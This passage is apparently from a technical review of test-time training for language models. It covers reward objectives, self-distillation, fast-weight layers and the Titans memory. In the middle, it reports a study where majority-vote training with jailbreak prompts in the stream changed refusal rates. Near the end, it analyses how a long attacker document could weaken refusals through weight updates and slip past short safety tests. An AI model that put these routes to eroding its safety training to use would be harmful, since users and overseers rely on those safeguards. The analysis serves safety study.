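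Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, which gives little credit for a rare breakthrough. TTT-Discover instead maximises

$$J = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the score and $\beta$ controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. The value of an attempt in the gradient step is then

$$A = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]} - 1$$

For example, three attempts might score 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary training subtracts the average score, which gives them values of −1, 0 and +1. With $\beta = 2$, the new objective gives −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so the step makes even the middle attempt less likely. The method adjusts $\beta$ for each starting solution, because a large $\beta$ makes early training unstable and a small $\beta$ no longer separates the attempts later on. It also subtracts a penalty when an attempt has become more probable than under the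 original weights, which limits how far the model drifts.

The best TriMul program ran in 1,161 microseconds on an NVIDIA H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The method also lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The problem dates from 1955 and concerns dividing a set of whole numbers in two. Sampling 25,600 solutions from the unchanged model, the same number as in the training run, reached 0.380906, so more than a third of the improvement needed no training. TTT-Discover also outscored the top entries in two past programming contests and the best established methods on a benchmark for removing noise from single-cell gene data. It did not set a record on a second inequality or in another contest for fast programs.

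To find out what the weight changes contributed, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method on TriMul and timed the best program from each run:

| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| New objective | Yes | 1,203 |
| Average score | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| New objective | No | 5,274 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

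Building on earlier solutions made the biggest difference. Adding training with the new objective cut the time by a further 42%, enough to beat the best human entry. Training barely helped without the earlier solutions, or with the ordinary objective.

Training on the score alone can also make the model's attempts too similar. *CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity signal to encourage different approaches. On five of six mathematical tasks, it did better than a matched version trained only on the score.

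Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the adapted model can perform poorly on average, as long as it finds one record-breaking solution. That solution is a program or a mathematical construction that people can check, so nobody needs the adapter once the run is over.

### Training on error messages

TTT-Discover needs a score that improves gradually. If a program can only pass or fail its tests, and every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero and equal the group's average, so the gradient vanishes. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training on the text of the feedback, such as a message reporting a division by zero on line 73.

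Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), uses one model in two roles. As the student, the model answers question $x$ with a sequence of tokens $y$, and the test environment returns feedback $f$. As the teacher, the same model reads the question together with the feedback. It writes nothing new, but recalculates how probable each token of the student's answer is in the light of the feedback. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's:

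$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The gradient step treats the teacher's predictions as fixed, because the teacher could otherwise drift towards the student and stop using the feedback.

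In one example, the model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and received feedback that it should not include $n$. The mistake is the "+ 1" at the end of the range. Suppose the student gives a token there a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.3. The token's value in the update is $\ln(0.3/0.9) = -1.1$, so the update makes the token less likely. If both give a token the same probability, its value is zero. The model can thus learn something about each token in a failed attempt, even if it has never solved the problem.

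Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on nine hard programming questions, one at a time, with a gradient step after every 16 attempts. Before training, the model had less than a 3% chance of solving a given question even once in 64 attempts. With training, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. The unchanged model did so in 41.5% of runs when its attempts were independent, and in 35.6% when its context included feedback from earlier attempts. That context filled up after about 1,000 attempts, and the oldest feedback then dropped out. Feedback stored in the weights takes up no space in the context, although later updates can overwrite it.

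Nine questions are a small sample, and the team kept only questions that at least one of the three methods had solved. The advantage may also depend on the task. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model that wrote programs for graphics chips. The model scored 26.3% with feedback from running the programs and 30.4% without it, and did worse with feedback in each of three runs.

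Hübotter and colleagues also checked for forgetting after an ordinary SDPO training run on many programming questions. The model's average score fell slightly, from 43.5 to 42.4, on tests of instruction following, writing and general knowledge, none of which measured refusals.

### Refusals under majority-vote training

Majority voting rewards whatever most of the answers have in common. When the test questions include a harmful request, the rewarded behavior could be refusal or compliance. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities on five instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Qwen family and three from the Llama family.

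The team trained each model with TTRL on problems from AMC, another mathematics competition, with 64 votes per prompt. In some runs they added 60 other prompts for every 100 mathematics problems, either harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals or harmless instructions from the public dataset UltraFeedback. Runs on mathematics alone lasted 250 steps, and mixed runs lasted 350 so that the model would still train on enough mathematics. The updates went into a rank-64 LoRA adapter, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. Another language model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the answers to harmful requests were harmful.

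The team used three collections of harmful requests. On the first, JailbreakV-28k, the harmful compliance rates were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With harmful requests | With harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 | 24 | 5 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
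| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Training on mathematics alone changed the compliance rate by at most six percentage points in 14 of the 15 pairings of model and collection. The exception was an improvement in Llama 3.2 3B, whose compliance with requests from WildJailbreak, the second collection, fell from 35% to 5%.

Training with harmful requests in the stream lowered the compliance rate in 13 of 15 cases. Khattar and colleagues attribute this to amplification, in which a model that mostly refuses gets rewards for refusing and then refuses more. The same process can also increase compliance. Qwen2.5 1.5B complied with 82% of the requests in the third collection, which consists of prompts tuned against Llama 3 8B. After training with such prompts in the stream, it complied with 94%.

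Amplification alone can't explain what happened to Qwen2.5 0.5B, which started at 74% on the same collection and ended at zero. Khattar and colleagues' TTRL program used the last token of each answer as its label. This suits mathematics problems, where the answer ends with the result, but the program did the same with ordinary prose. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 47 of 64 answers comply and 17 refuse, a refusal can still win the vote with 12 of 64, provided that 12 refusals end in the same word and no more than five of the other answers share an ending. The stronger refusals are therefore partly a side effect of how the program extracts labels, and a provider using a different extraction rule could get a different result.

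This also helps explain why these results differ from those of Antonelli and colleagues, who found that some models became more likely to comply after training on the words of a harmful request. Majority voting trains on the model's responses instead, and most of the models trained this way already refused most harmful requests.

The training that strengthened refusals also lowered mathematics scores. Llama 3.2 3B started at 22.0% on AMC and reached 31.5% after training on mathematics alone. With JailbreakV-28k requests in the stream, it scored 18.1%, lower than before training. Llama 3 8B dropped to zero when the stream included the prompts tuned against it. Khattar and colleagues found in the training logs that the models had begun to reuse stock phrases on unrelated problems. Llama 3.2 1B often described a problem as a classic whose answer was 0.

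The harmless instructions are the more worrying case, because an ordinary stream of requests would contain many of them. Training on them raised harmful compliance in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the training rewards following instructions, and that the habit extends to harmful ones. The runs on mathematics alone support part of this account, since they show that the effect depends on what the model trains on. But the vote only measures whether an answer ends like the others, not how well it follows its instruction. Training on the same prompts with random rewards would show whether the reward matters or whether the prompts alone are enough.

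Rises of two or three points may be noise, because Llama 3.2 1B's compliance on WildJailbreak before training was 20% in one of the paper's comparisons and 6% in another. Increases of 11 to 16 points in three of the five models are harder to dismiss. But all five models are small, and the results may not hold for larger models with more thorough safety training.

Khattar and colleagues also tried a simple filter that gives no reward unless the majority label is a number. When the stream included JailbreakV-28k requests, the filter prevented both the change in refusals and the loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5 0.5B. Prompts written to exploit the training could still get past the filter and make models more harmful.

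If a provider used TTRL to train one model on many users' requests, one user's harmless instructions could make the model more likely to fulfil another's harmful request. Training a separate adapter for each user would confine the effect to that user's sessions.

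## Layers that train a small model while reading

TTRL and the ARC methods finish their gradient steps before the model answers. A language model can also contain layers that take gradient steps as it reads, after every token or every few hundred tokens. These steps use only the text in the context as training data.

Researchers built these layers mainly to reduce the computation needed for long inputs. A transformer's attention layers compare each new token with the keys of all earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the context. A recurrent neural network keeps a hidden state, a fixed number of values that it updates after each token. Its computation per token stays constant, but the state has to compress everything the network has read. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the predictions of Mamba, a popular recurrent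 design, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens of context, while a transformer's kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, the longest context in the comparison.

In a test-time training layer, or TTT layer, the hidden state is itself a small model that the layer updates by gradient descent as it reads. Ordinary training compresses a huge amount of text into a model's weights, and the TTT layer was designed to do the same on a small scale.

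### Keys, values and queries

A TTT layer receives a vector $x_t$ for each token and multiplies it by three matrices:

$$k_t = \theta_K x_t, \qquad v_t = \theta_V x_t, \qquad q_t = \theta_Q x_t$$

The key $k_t$ is the input on which the small model $f$ trains, and the value $v_t$ is the output it should learn to give. The query $q_t$ is the input the layer uses to read something back out. Sun and colleagues call these the training view, the label view and the test view of the token. The loss measures how badly $f$ maps the key to the value, and one gradient step revises its weights $W$:

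$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(k_t; W) - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

The layer then passes $z_t = f(q_t; W_t)$ on to the rest of the network.

$W$ holds the fast weights, and the three $\theta$ matrices are slow weights. The outer loop trains the slow weights on next-token loss, like the rest of the network, by differentiating through the inner-loop steps. It therefore learns keys and values whose storage in $W$ helps the network predict text. It also learns each token's step size and the starting weights $W_0$, which are the same for every sequence.

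In TTT-Linear, $f$ is a single square matrix. In TTT-MLP, it is a two-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP) whose first layer expands its input to four times the width. Both versions normalise the result and add the input back to it, which keeps the inner loop stable.

### Storing two values in a small matrix

The arithmetic is easiest to follow without those additions. Let $f(k) = Wk$, where $W$ is a two-by-two matrix that starts at zero, and let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient step is then

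$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \, (v - Wk) \, k^\top$$

In an example with a step size of 0.5, the key is $(1, 0)$, which has length one, and the value is $(4, 0)$. At first $Wk$ is zero, so the error is the whole value and the first step writes half of it. Reading with the same key then returns $(2, 0)$, or 50% of the value. A second step on the same pair corrects half of the remaining error and brings the result to $(3, 0)$, or 75%. A third would bring it to 87.5%.

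Now the layer reads a second pair, with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the value $(0, 4)$. This key also has length one, but it points partly in the same direction as the first. The matrix already returns $(1.8, 0)$ for it, although the layer has never stored anything under it. One gradient step gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2.46 & -0.72 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second key now returns $(0.9, 2)$, halfway to its target. The first key returns $(2.46, 1.2)$ instead of $(3, 0)$, so it has lost part of its own value and gained part of the second key's. If the second key had been $(0, 1)$, at a right angle to the first, the first key would still return $(3, 0)$.

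A matrix with $d$ input dimensions has room for only $d$ keys at right angles to each other. A context of 100,000 tokens contains far more keys than that, so some must overlap. Hübotter and colleagues describe the same shortage of dimensions in ordinary language models. The outer loop can reduce the harm from this overlap by giving similar keys to related things, but a state of fixed size can't store everything.

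### From linear attention to the delta rule

The update in the example is called the delta rule. DeltaNet, an earlier recurrent design, applies it after every token, and Sun and colleagues point out that DeltaNet is TTT-Linear without the normalisation, the added input and the grouping of tokens into batches. The rule subtracts $Wk$, the matrix's current output for the key $k$, from the value $v$ before updating the matrix. Without that subtraction, the update becomes $W \leftarrow W + \eta \, v k^\top$, which is the rule used in linear attention and in Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers.

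If linear attention stored the first pair three times, it would return 50%, 100% and then 150% of the value. The difference also matters when a text corrects itself. If a report says a meeting is on Monday and later moves it to Thursday, a delta-rule layer with a step size of 1 can completely replace the first value, provided both sentences produce the same key of length one. Linear attention would return the sum of the two values.

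Sun and colleagues prove that linear attention is also gradient descent, with every gradient computed at the starting weights $W_0 = 0$. At those weights the matrix returns zero for every key, so there is no output to subtract from the target value. The delta rule computes each gradient at the latest weights, so the layer must process tokens one after another.

As a compromise, TTT-Linear processes 16 tokens at a time. It calculates all 16 gradients at the weights left by the previous batch, so a chip can compute them in parallel. In a model with 125 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens, switching from one batch of 2,048 to batches of 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, more than any other design change. The final version reached 11.09, compared with 15.23 for linear attention, though part of that gain came from a better surrounding network.

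The team trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear was about as good as Mamba and a standard transformer. With 8,000, it beat Mamba, and its advantage grew with context length. TTT-MLP did better than TTT-Linear on the longest contexts, where its larger state helped, but it was much slower in practice than expected from its number of operations.

### What to store, and how large a step to take

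A TTT layer normally stores the key and value of the same token. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, argue for pairing each value with the key of the token before it. The fast weights then learn to predict what follows a token, which is closer to what the whole network is trained to do. Their Falcon layers include versions with the delta rule and with the additive rule of linear attention.

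Falcon also adjusts the step to the length of the key. Suppose the first key in the worked example had been $(2, 0)$, with the step size still at 0.5. The first step would return 200% of the value, the second would take it back to zero, and further steps would swing between the two forever. Falcon avoids this by dividing the step size by the squared length of the key:

$$\eta_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\lVert k_{t-1} \rVert^2 + \lambda_t + \varepsilon}$$

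Here $\beta_t$ sets how much of the error to correct, $\lambda_t$ controls how quickly old content fades, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\beta_t = 0.5$ and both $\lambda_t$ and $\varepsilon$ near zero, the layer returns 50% and then 75% for a key of any length.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with about 130 million parameters on roughly 49 billion tokens of educational web text. On held-out text of the same kind, the delta-rule version had a lower perplexity (17.10) than Gated DeltaNet, the best recurrent competitor (17.32), and a transformer (17.38). On Wikipedia text, its perplexity was higher than Gated DeltaNet's (33.00 against 30.99). In a second experiment, models trained to add numbers of up to 32 digits were tested on numbers of 33 to 48 digits. An additive version that learns from a window of recent pairs scored 87.2%, compared with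 65.8% for the transformer and 68.8% for the delta-rule version that had done best on web text. These refinements are useful at a small scale, but the language models read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so the results provide little evidence about long memories.

### Linear attention under another name?

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that extra gradient steps during use made two existing TTT designs perform worse, even though their fast weights fitted the keys and values more closely. The designs were LaCT, which updates its fast weights in large chunks of tokens, and ViTTT, an image classifier. If a TTT layer works by storing values under keys, storing them more accurately should have improved the results.

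They then retrained the models with the sign of every inner-loop step reversed, so that each step increased the loss. LaCT's perplexity on text was 16.19, slightly better than the ordinary version's 16.43. Replacing the query with the key, which would ruin normal attention, gave 16.18.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers don't store and retrieve anything in the usual sense. They prove that if $f$ ends in a plain matrix $W$, with no constant added to its output, then the layer's output after a series of steps is

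$$z_t = \Big( W_0 + \sum_{i} g_i \, \phi_i(k_i)^\top \Big) \, \phi_{t+1}(q_t)$$

where $\phi$ stands for everything in $f$ before the final matrix, and $g_i$ is the correction to the output that step $i$ asks for. This is a sum of products of values and keys, multiplied by a query, as in linear attention. The outer loop learns the projections that produce the keys, values and queries, so it can adapt them to whatever the inner loop does.

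LaCT and ViTTT use the additive rule, which helps explain the result with reversed steps. Reversing a step writes $-vk^\top$ instead of $vk^\top$, and the network can cancel the change by learning to produce values with the opposite sign. A delta-rule layer can't cancel the reversal as easily. In the worked example, reversed steps would increase the error by 50% each time, so the layer would return −50% of the value and then −125%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the argument describes TTT-Linear, which trains on the squared error.

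The practical part of the critique is stronger. Training only the final matrix of LaCT's small model improved perplexity to 15.93 and made the layer more than twice as fast. Reducing the layer to linear attention raised perplexity to 16.80 but allowed a parallel version to run about 29 times as fast as the original. Much of the complexity in this kind of layer evidently helps little, at least in LaCT. Nonlinear fast weights may still be useful. In *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), a model with a small MLP as its state averaged 54.5% on six standard tests, compared with 53.0% for a transformer.

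The equivalence is mildly reassuring for safety. If the update amounts to a form of attention, reading a text through such a layer is closer to putting the text in a transformer's context than to fine-tuning the transformer on it. A harmful text can still influence the answer, as it can in any context, but the sum in the formula does not change the network's other weights. The proof covers only layers that train on keys and values, and Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude designs that train on the network's final predictions.

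### Training on the next token

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) introduces the main design of that kind, TTT-E2E, which is built from a nearly standard transformer. Each transformer block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In TTT-E2E, attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens, so anything older has to be stored in the MLPs' weights.

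The model reads a batch of 1,000 tokens and computes its ordinary next-token loss on them. It then takes one gradient step on the MLPs in the last quarter of its blocks and reads the next batch with the new weights. The attention window has to be at least as long as a batch, because attention must cover the tokens on which the MLPs haven't trained yet. Attention layers, embeddings and normalisation layers stay fixed, since changing them made training unstable. Each block with an updated MLP also has a second MLP that never changes, intended as "safe" storage for knowledge from pretraining.

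So far, this is dynamic evaluation with a few restrictions. The difference is in the outer loop. Models in dynamic evaluation have learned to predict text with fixed weights, and nothing in their training prepares them for updates. TTT-E2E's outer loop treats every training text as if it were a test text, runs the inner-loop steps on it and minimises the loss along the way:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T/b} \; \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{batch } i} \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

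Here $T$ is the length of the text, $b$ is the batch size, and $W_{i-1}$ are the weights after training on the first $i-1$ batches. The model thus learns starting weights from which a gradient step helps. In a small experiment without attention, updates in the style of dynamic evaluation barely improved on a model with no memory, but the same kind of updates came close to matching full attention when combined with the new outer loop.

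At full scale, Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 164 billion tokens and tested them on books, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than a transformer with full attention at every position in the text. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as the context grew. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed its input 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

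TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention comes mostly from the early part of the text and is already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any gradient step. The team's explanation is that a fixed model has to be ready for everything it might read, while TTT-E2E's starting weights need to be good only until the first update. Later updates maintain the advantage. The amount of storage, which depends on how many layers are updated, also matters. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention on longer contexts. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve brought little further improvement.

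The main drawback is slow training. The outer loop has to compute gradients of gradients, so training took 3.4 times as long as for an ordinary transformer at a context of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pretraining.

### What the weights fail to recall

A model with a low average loss may still be unable to quote what it has read. Tandon and colleagues also hid a passkey in a long irrelevant text and asked the models to repeat it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the share of the text that fits in the attention window.

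| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention | Window only, no updates | TTT-E2E | Share of text in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 | 100 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| 64,000 | 100 | 13 | 13 | 12.5 |
| 128,000 | 99 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

TTT-E2E's scores follow the last column almost exactly. It apparently finds the passkey when the attention window still covers it and almost never otherwise, so the gradient steps don't help with this task. The other recurrent designs did no better. This makes sense for a next-token objective, because a random string in an unrelated text doesn't help predict what comes next. One gradient step on 1,000 tokens changes the weights mainly to capture patterns that help predict many of those tokens, such as the text's style or recurring names.

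Poor recall of exact details may be fine for a user who wants a summary in the style of a novel, but not for one who needs a clause number from page 12 of a contract. For the second user, the model would also need some full attention or a search tool. One small advantage of poor recall is that a password in the context probably leaves no retrievable copy in the weights.

### Turning existing MLPs into fast weights

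The developers of all these designs trained their models from scratch, which is expensive. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, a paper from ByteDance Seed and Peking University, start from a finished model instead. The MLP in most current language models has three matrices. Two of them, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, turn the input into a list of intermediate values $z$, and the third, $W_{\text{down}}$, turns $z$ into the output. In-Place TTT keeps the first two fixed, treats $W_{\text{down}}$ as fast weights, and leaves attention unchanged.

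The model processes a chunk of text, usually 512 or 1,024 tokens, with the current matrix. It then adds a correction and moves on to the next chunk:

$$W_{\text{down}} \leftarrow W_{\text{down}} + \eta \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{chunk}} \hat{v}_t \, z_t^\top$$

The intermediate values $z_t$ serve as the key. The target $\hat{v}_t$ is a learned mixture of the embeddings of nearby tokens, including those that come after token $t$ in the same chunk. Suppose a contract contains "supplier Halvorsen", and each word is one token. In-Place TTT links "supplier" with "Halvorsen", so when "supplier" appears again several chunks later, the updated matrix makes "Halvorsen" more likely. Feng and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which different words have nearly perpendicular embeddings. A layer that stored each token under itself would link "supplier" with "supplier", which would not help prediction.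 Falcon shifts its pairs for the same reason.

The updates are only added together, so the order of the chunks doesn't affect the sum and a cluster of chips can process them in parallel. The new output is therefore the old MLP's output plus a linear-attention term over earlier chunks. Memory use and reading speed hardly changed in the team's tests.

A pretrained model needs further training before it can use these updates. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 35 billion more tokens, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and gave an identical copy the same training without the updates. They compared the two on RULER, a set of artificial tasks with long inputs, including searches for hidden strings. Scores are percentages.

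| Length of input (tokens) | Same training, no updates | In-Place TTT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| 32,000 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| 64,000 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| 128,000 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| 256,000 | 41.7 | 43.9 |

The gains are modest and largest where the original model performs poorly. At 64,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B-Base also improved, by 2.1 and 2.7 points. In a separate experiment with 4-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, the updates raised a sliding-window model's score at 8,000 tokens from 9.9 to 26.8. A model with full attention and no updates scored 38.1, so the updates recovered some of the lost recall but couldn't replace full attention.

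*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) develops the idea further. Its target for each layer is the internal state that the model computes at the next position. It also replaces the gradient step with a direct solution that takes the overlap between keys into account. For the two overlapping keys in the worked example, such a solution exists and is exact:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

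This matrix returns $(4, 0)$ for the first key and $(0, 4)$ for the second, with no interference. With thousands of keys, the solution can only be approximate. Even so, in tests on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, correcting for overlap made this the only method in the comparison that consistently beat the released model on RULER. General abilities did not suffer.

### Which weights change, and when they change back

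These designs have similar formulas, but only some of them rewrite anything that safety training could have shaped. The third column applies if a developer gives the finished model ordinary safety training, which adjusts all of its slow weights.

| Design | Rewritten during use | Shaped by safety training? | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP | The small model inside each TTT layer | Only its starting weights $W_0$ | At each new sequence |
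| Falcon | One matrix in each attention head | No, it starts at zero | At each new sequence |
| TTT-E2E | One of the two MLPs in each block of the last quarter | Yes | At each new sequence |
| In-Place TTT | $W_{\text{down}}$ in selected MLPs | Yes | At each document boundary |

In TTT-Linear and Falcon, the matrices that safety training mostly acts on stay fixed, but in the other two, the text in the context changes matrices that help produce refusals. The unchanged second MLP in TTT-E2E should preserve some of what the model learned, but Tandon and colleagues designed it for factual knowledge, and refusals may not end up there. They worked only with base models, which have had no safety training, and Feng and colleagues measured reasoning and long-context scores but not refusals. It is therefore still unknown whether a long document can weaken a model's refusals through these updates.

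The effect on safety training may be smaller than in ordinary fine-tuning, because TTT-E2E takes only one step per 1,000 tokens and the outer loop has trained the model to stay useful after each step. A developer could also run safety training with the inner loop switched on, so that the model learns to refuse after updates as well as before them. But a text of 128,000 tokens still produces about 128 gradient steps, possibly on an attacker's words. TTT-E2E also trains on its own output, taking a step after every 1,000 tokens it writes. If it has begun to comply with a harmful request, that step presumably makes further compliance more likely. The team checked this self-training only by having another model score continuations of books and by reading about 20 samples.

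Feng and colleagues restore the pretrained matrix at document boundaries to stop information from one text leaking into the next. The update formula doesn't enforce this reset, so the software that serves the model has to do it for every conversation. It also has to keep each user's fast weights separate. In the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E, these make up 88 million parameters, about an eighth of the model. The software could just as easily save the fast weights and load them again the next day, which would turn a memory of one context into a lasting change.

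Batching also means that short safety tests can miss the weight updates. Most refusal tests use prompts of a few sentences, far short of the 1,000 tokens that trigger TTT-E2E's first gradient step. If the answers are also short, such a test measures only the model's starting weights, not the weights it has after reading 50,000 tokens of a document.

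## Neural memories that store what is surprising

The fast weights in a TTT layer have a fixed size, and a long text soon fills them. A delta-rule layer can replace the value stored under a key it meets again, but it can't clear out material that is no longer useful. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), which presents a family of designs from Google Research, keeps the TTT layer's loss and adds a way to forget. It starts from the observation that people tend to remember events that violate their expectations. Its neural memory is a small network inside the model, and the network's weights change most when its output is furthest from the target.

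### Surprise, momentum and forgetting

Behrouz and colleagues define surprise as the gradient of the key-value loss. When the memory already returns nearly the right value for a token's key, the gradient is close to zero and the token barely changes the memory, while a large error changes it a lot. The error is measured on the layer's internal vectors, so a common word may cause more surprise than a rare one.

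Writing in proportion to the gradient has a drawback. After a few large steps the gradient can become very small, and the memory may miss what comes right after a surprising passage. Titans therefore carries part of the earlier surprise forward as momentum. It also has a forgetting gate, which shrinks all the memory's weights before each write. If $W$ stands for these weights and $S$ for the accumulated surprise, the full rule is

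$$S_t = \mu_t S_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad W_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\, W_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ sets how much earlier surprise carries over, and $\eta_t$ is the size of the new step. The gate $\alpha_t$ ranges from 0, which keeps the whole memory, to 1, which clears it. The network computes all three from the current token, so it can lower $\mu_t$ or raise $\alpha_t$ when the topic changes. The outer loop trains the slow weights that compute these values.

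### The rule on three tokens

Suppose the memory is a row of three weights that start at zero. Three tokens have the keys $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, so each weight is what the memory returns for one token. The values to store are 8, 1 and 4. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.5 throughout.

| Token | Value | $\mu$ | $\alpha$ | Surprise $S$ | Memory $W$ afterwards |
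|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | (2, 0.5, 0) | (5.6, 0.5, 0) |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 2) | (2.8, 0.25, 2) |

The network writes half of the first token's value to memory. At the second token, the gate reduces that entry from 4 to 3.6, and momentum then adds 2. The third token begins a new topic, so the network drops the momentum and sets the gate to 0.5, which halves both older entries. With the earlier settings, the memory would have ended at $(6.04, 0.70, 2)$, and the first entry would still have been growing.

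Momentum works a little differently here than the comparison with human attention suggests. While the model reads the second token, all the surprise left over from the first goes into the first token's entry, and the second token still stores only half of its small value. In a memory this simple, momentum helps a later token only if its key overlaps with the surprising one. The memory in Titans usually has two or more layers, and its tokens share weights, so the effect is harder to trace there.

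The gate also has to stay almost closed for most of a long text. At a constant $\alpha$ of 0.1, an entry loses half its strength in about seven tokens. For an entry to keep half its strength after 10,000 tokens, $\alpha$ would have to average about 0.00007.

### Three parts and three ways to join them

A Titans model uses ordinary attention over a limited window as an exact short-term memory, and the neural memory as a compressed record of older text. It also places a few persistent tokens in front of the input, which are learned vectors that don't depend on the text and stay fixed during use. Behrouz and colleagues intend them to hold knowledge about the task. They may also offset attention's tendency to put too much weight on the first tokens of a sequence.

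The team tried three ways of combining these parts. In memory as a context (MAC), the model cuts the text into segments and uses each one to query the memory. It puts the retrieved vectors between the persistent tokens and the segment. Attention then runs over the whole sequence, and its output updates the memory, so attention can filter out tokens that aren't worth storing.

In memory as a gate (MAG), attention and the neural memory process the input in parallel, and a nonlinear gate combines their outputs. In memory as a layer (MAL), the memory processes the text first, and attention then processes the memory's output. Most earlier hybrids of recurrent layers and attention also use this sequential design. Behrouz and colleagues also tested the memory without attention.

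### Finding one item and finding many

The Titans models were small, with 170 to 760 million parameters, and trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens. Behrouz and colleagues then hid a single item in texts of up to 16,000 tokens and asked for it back. These are the percentages of correct answers at the longest length:

| Model | Passkey | Number | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
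| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| TTT | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Titans, memory only | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Titans, MAL | 97.8 | 96.4 | 90.4 |
| Titans, MAG | 97.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Titans, MAC | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |

Forgetting seems to account for much of the advantage over TTT layers. On a long-context test, the memory-only model scored 92.7%. Its score fell to 85.6% without the forgetting gate, 87.1% without momentum, and 85.3% with a one-layer memory. Removing the persistent tokens made almost no difference.

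A single hidden item is an easy case for such a memory because few other keys compete with it. *Nested Learning*, a later paper by much the same team (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), reports harder versions of the test. Titans found the passkey every time at 16,000 tokens, while a transformer scored 79.8%. But forgetting doesn't stop overlapping keys from interfering with each other, and with many keys in the text, Titans scored 8.2% and the transformer 61.4%.

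The most striking claim for Titans comes from BABILong, a benchmark that tests whether a model can combine facts scattered through very long documents. After fine-tuning on the benchmark, a small MAC model beat both GPT-4 and a Llama model that had a search tool and about 70 times as many parameters. The larger models were not fine-tuned this way, so the comparison is uneven. Titans also came first in a few-shot version of the test, but *Nested Learning* acknowledges that all the small models can do much worse on BABILong without fine-tuning.

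### What other teams found

Google released no code with the paper, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the model from its description. They had to guess at several important details. The description doesn't specify whether the model predicts from its last segment or from all of them, or how it shrinks the output of attention back to the length of the segment. It also omits whether MAC blocks can be stacked and how many attention heads and layers the models had. Di Nepi and colleagues add that the original experiments never isolated the effect of the updates during use. For example, training a model without momentum also changes everything else the model learns.

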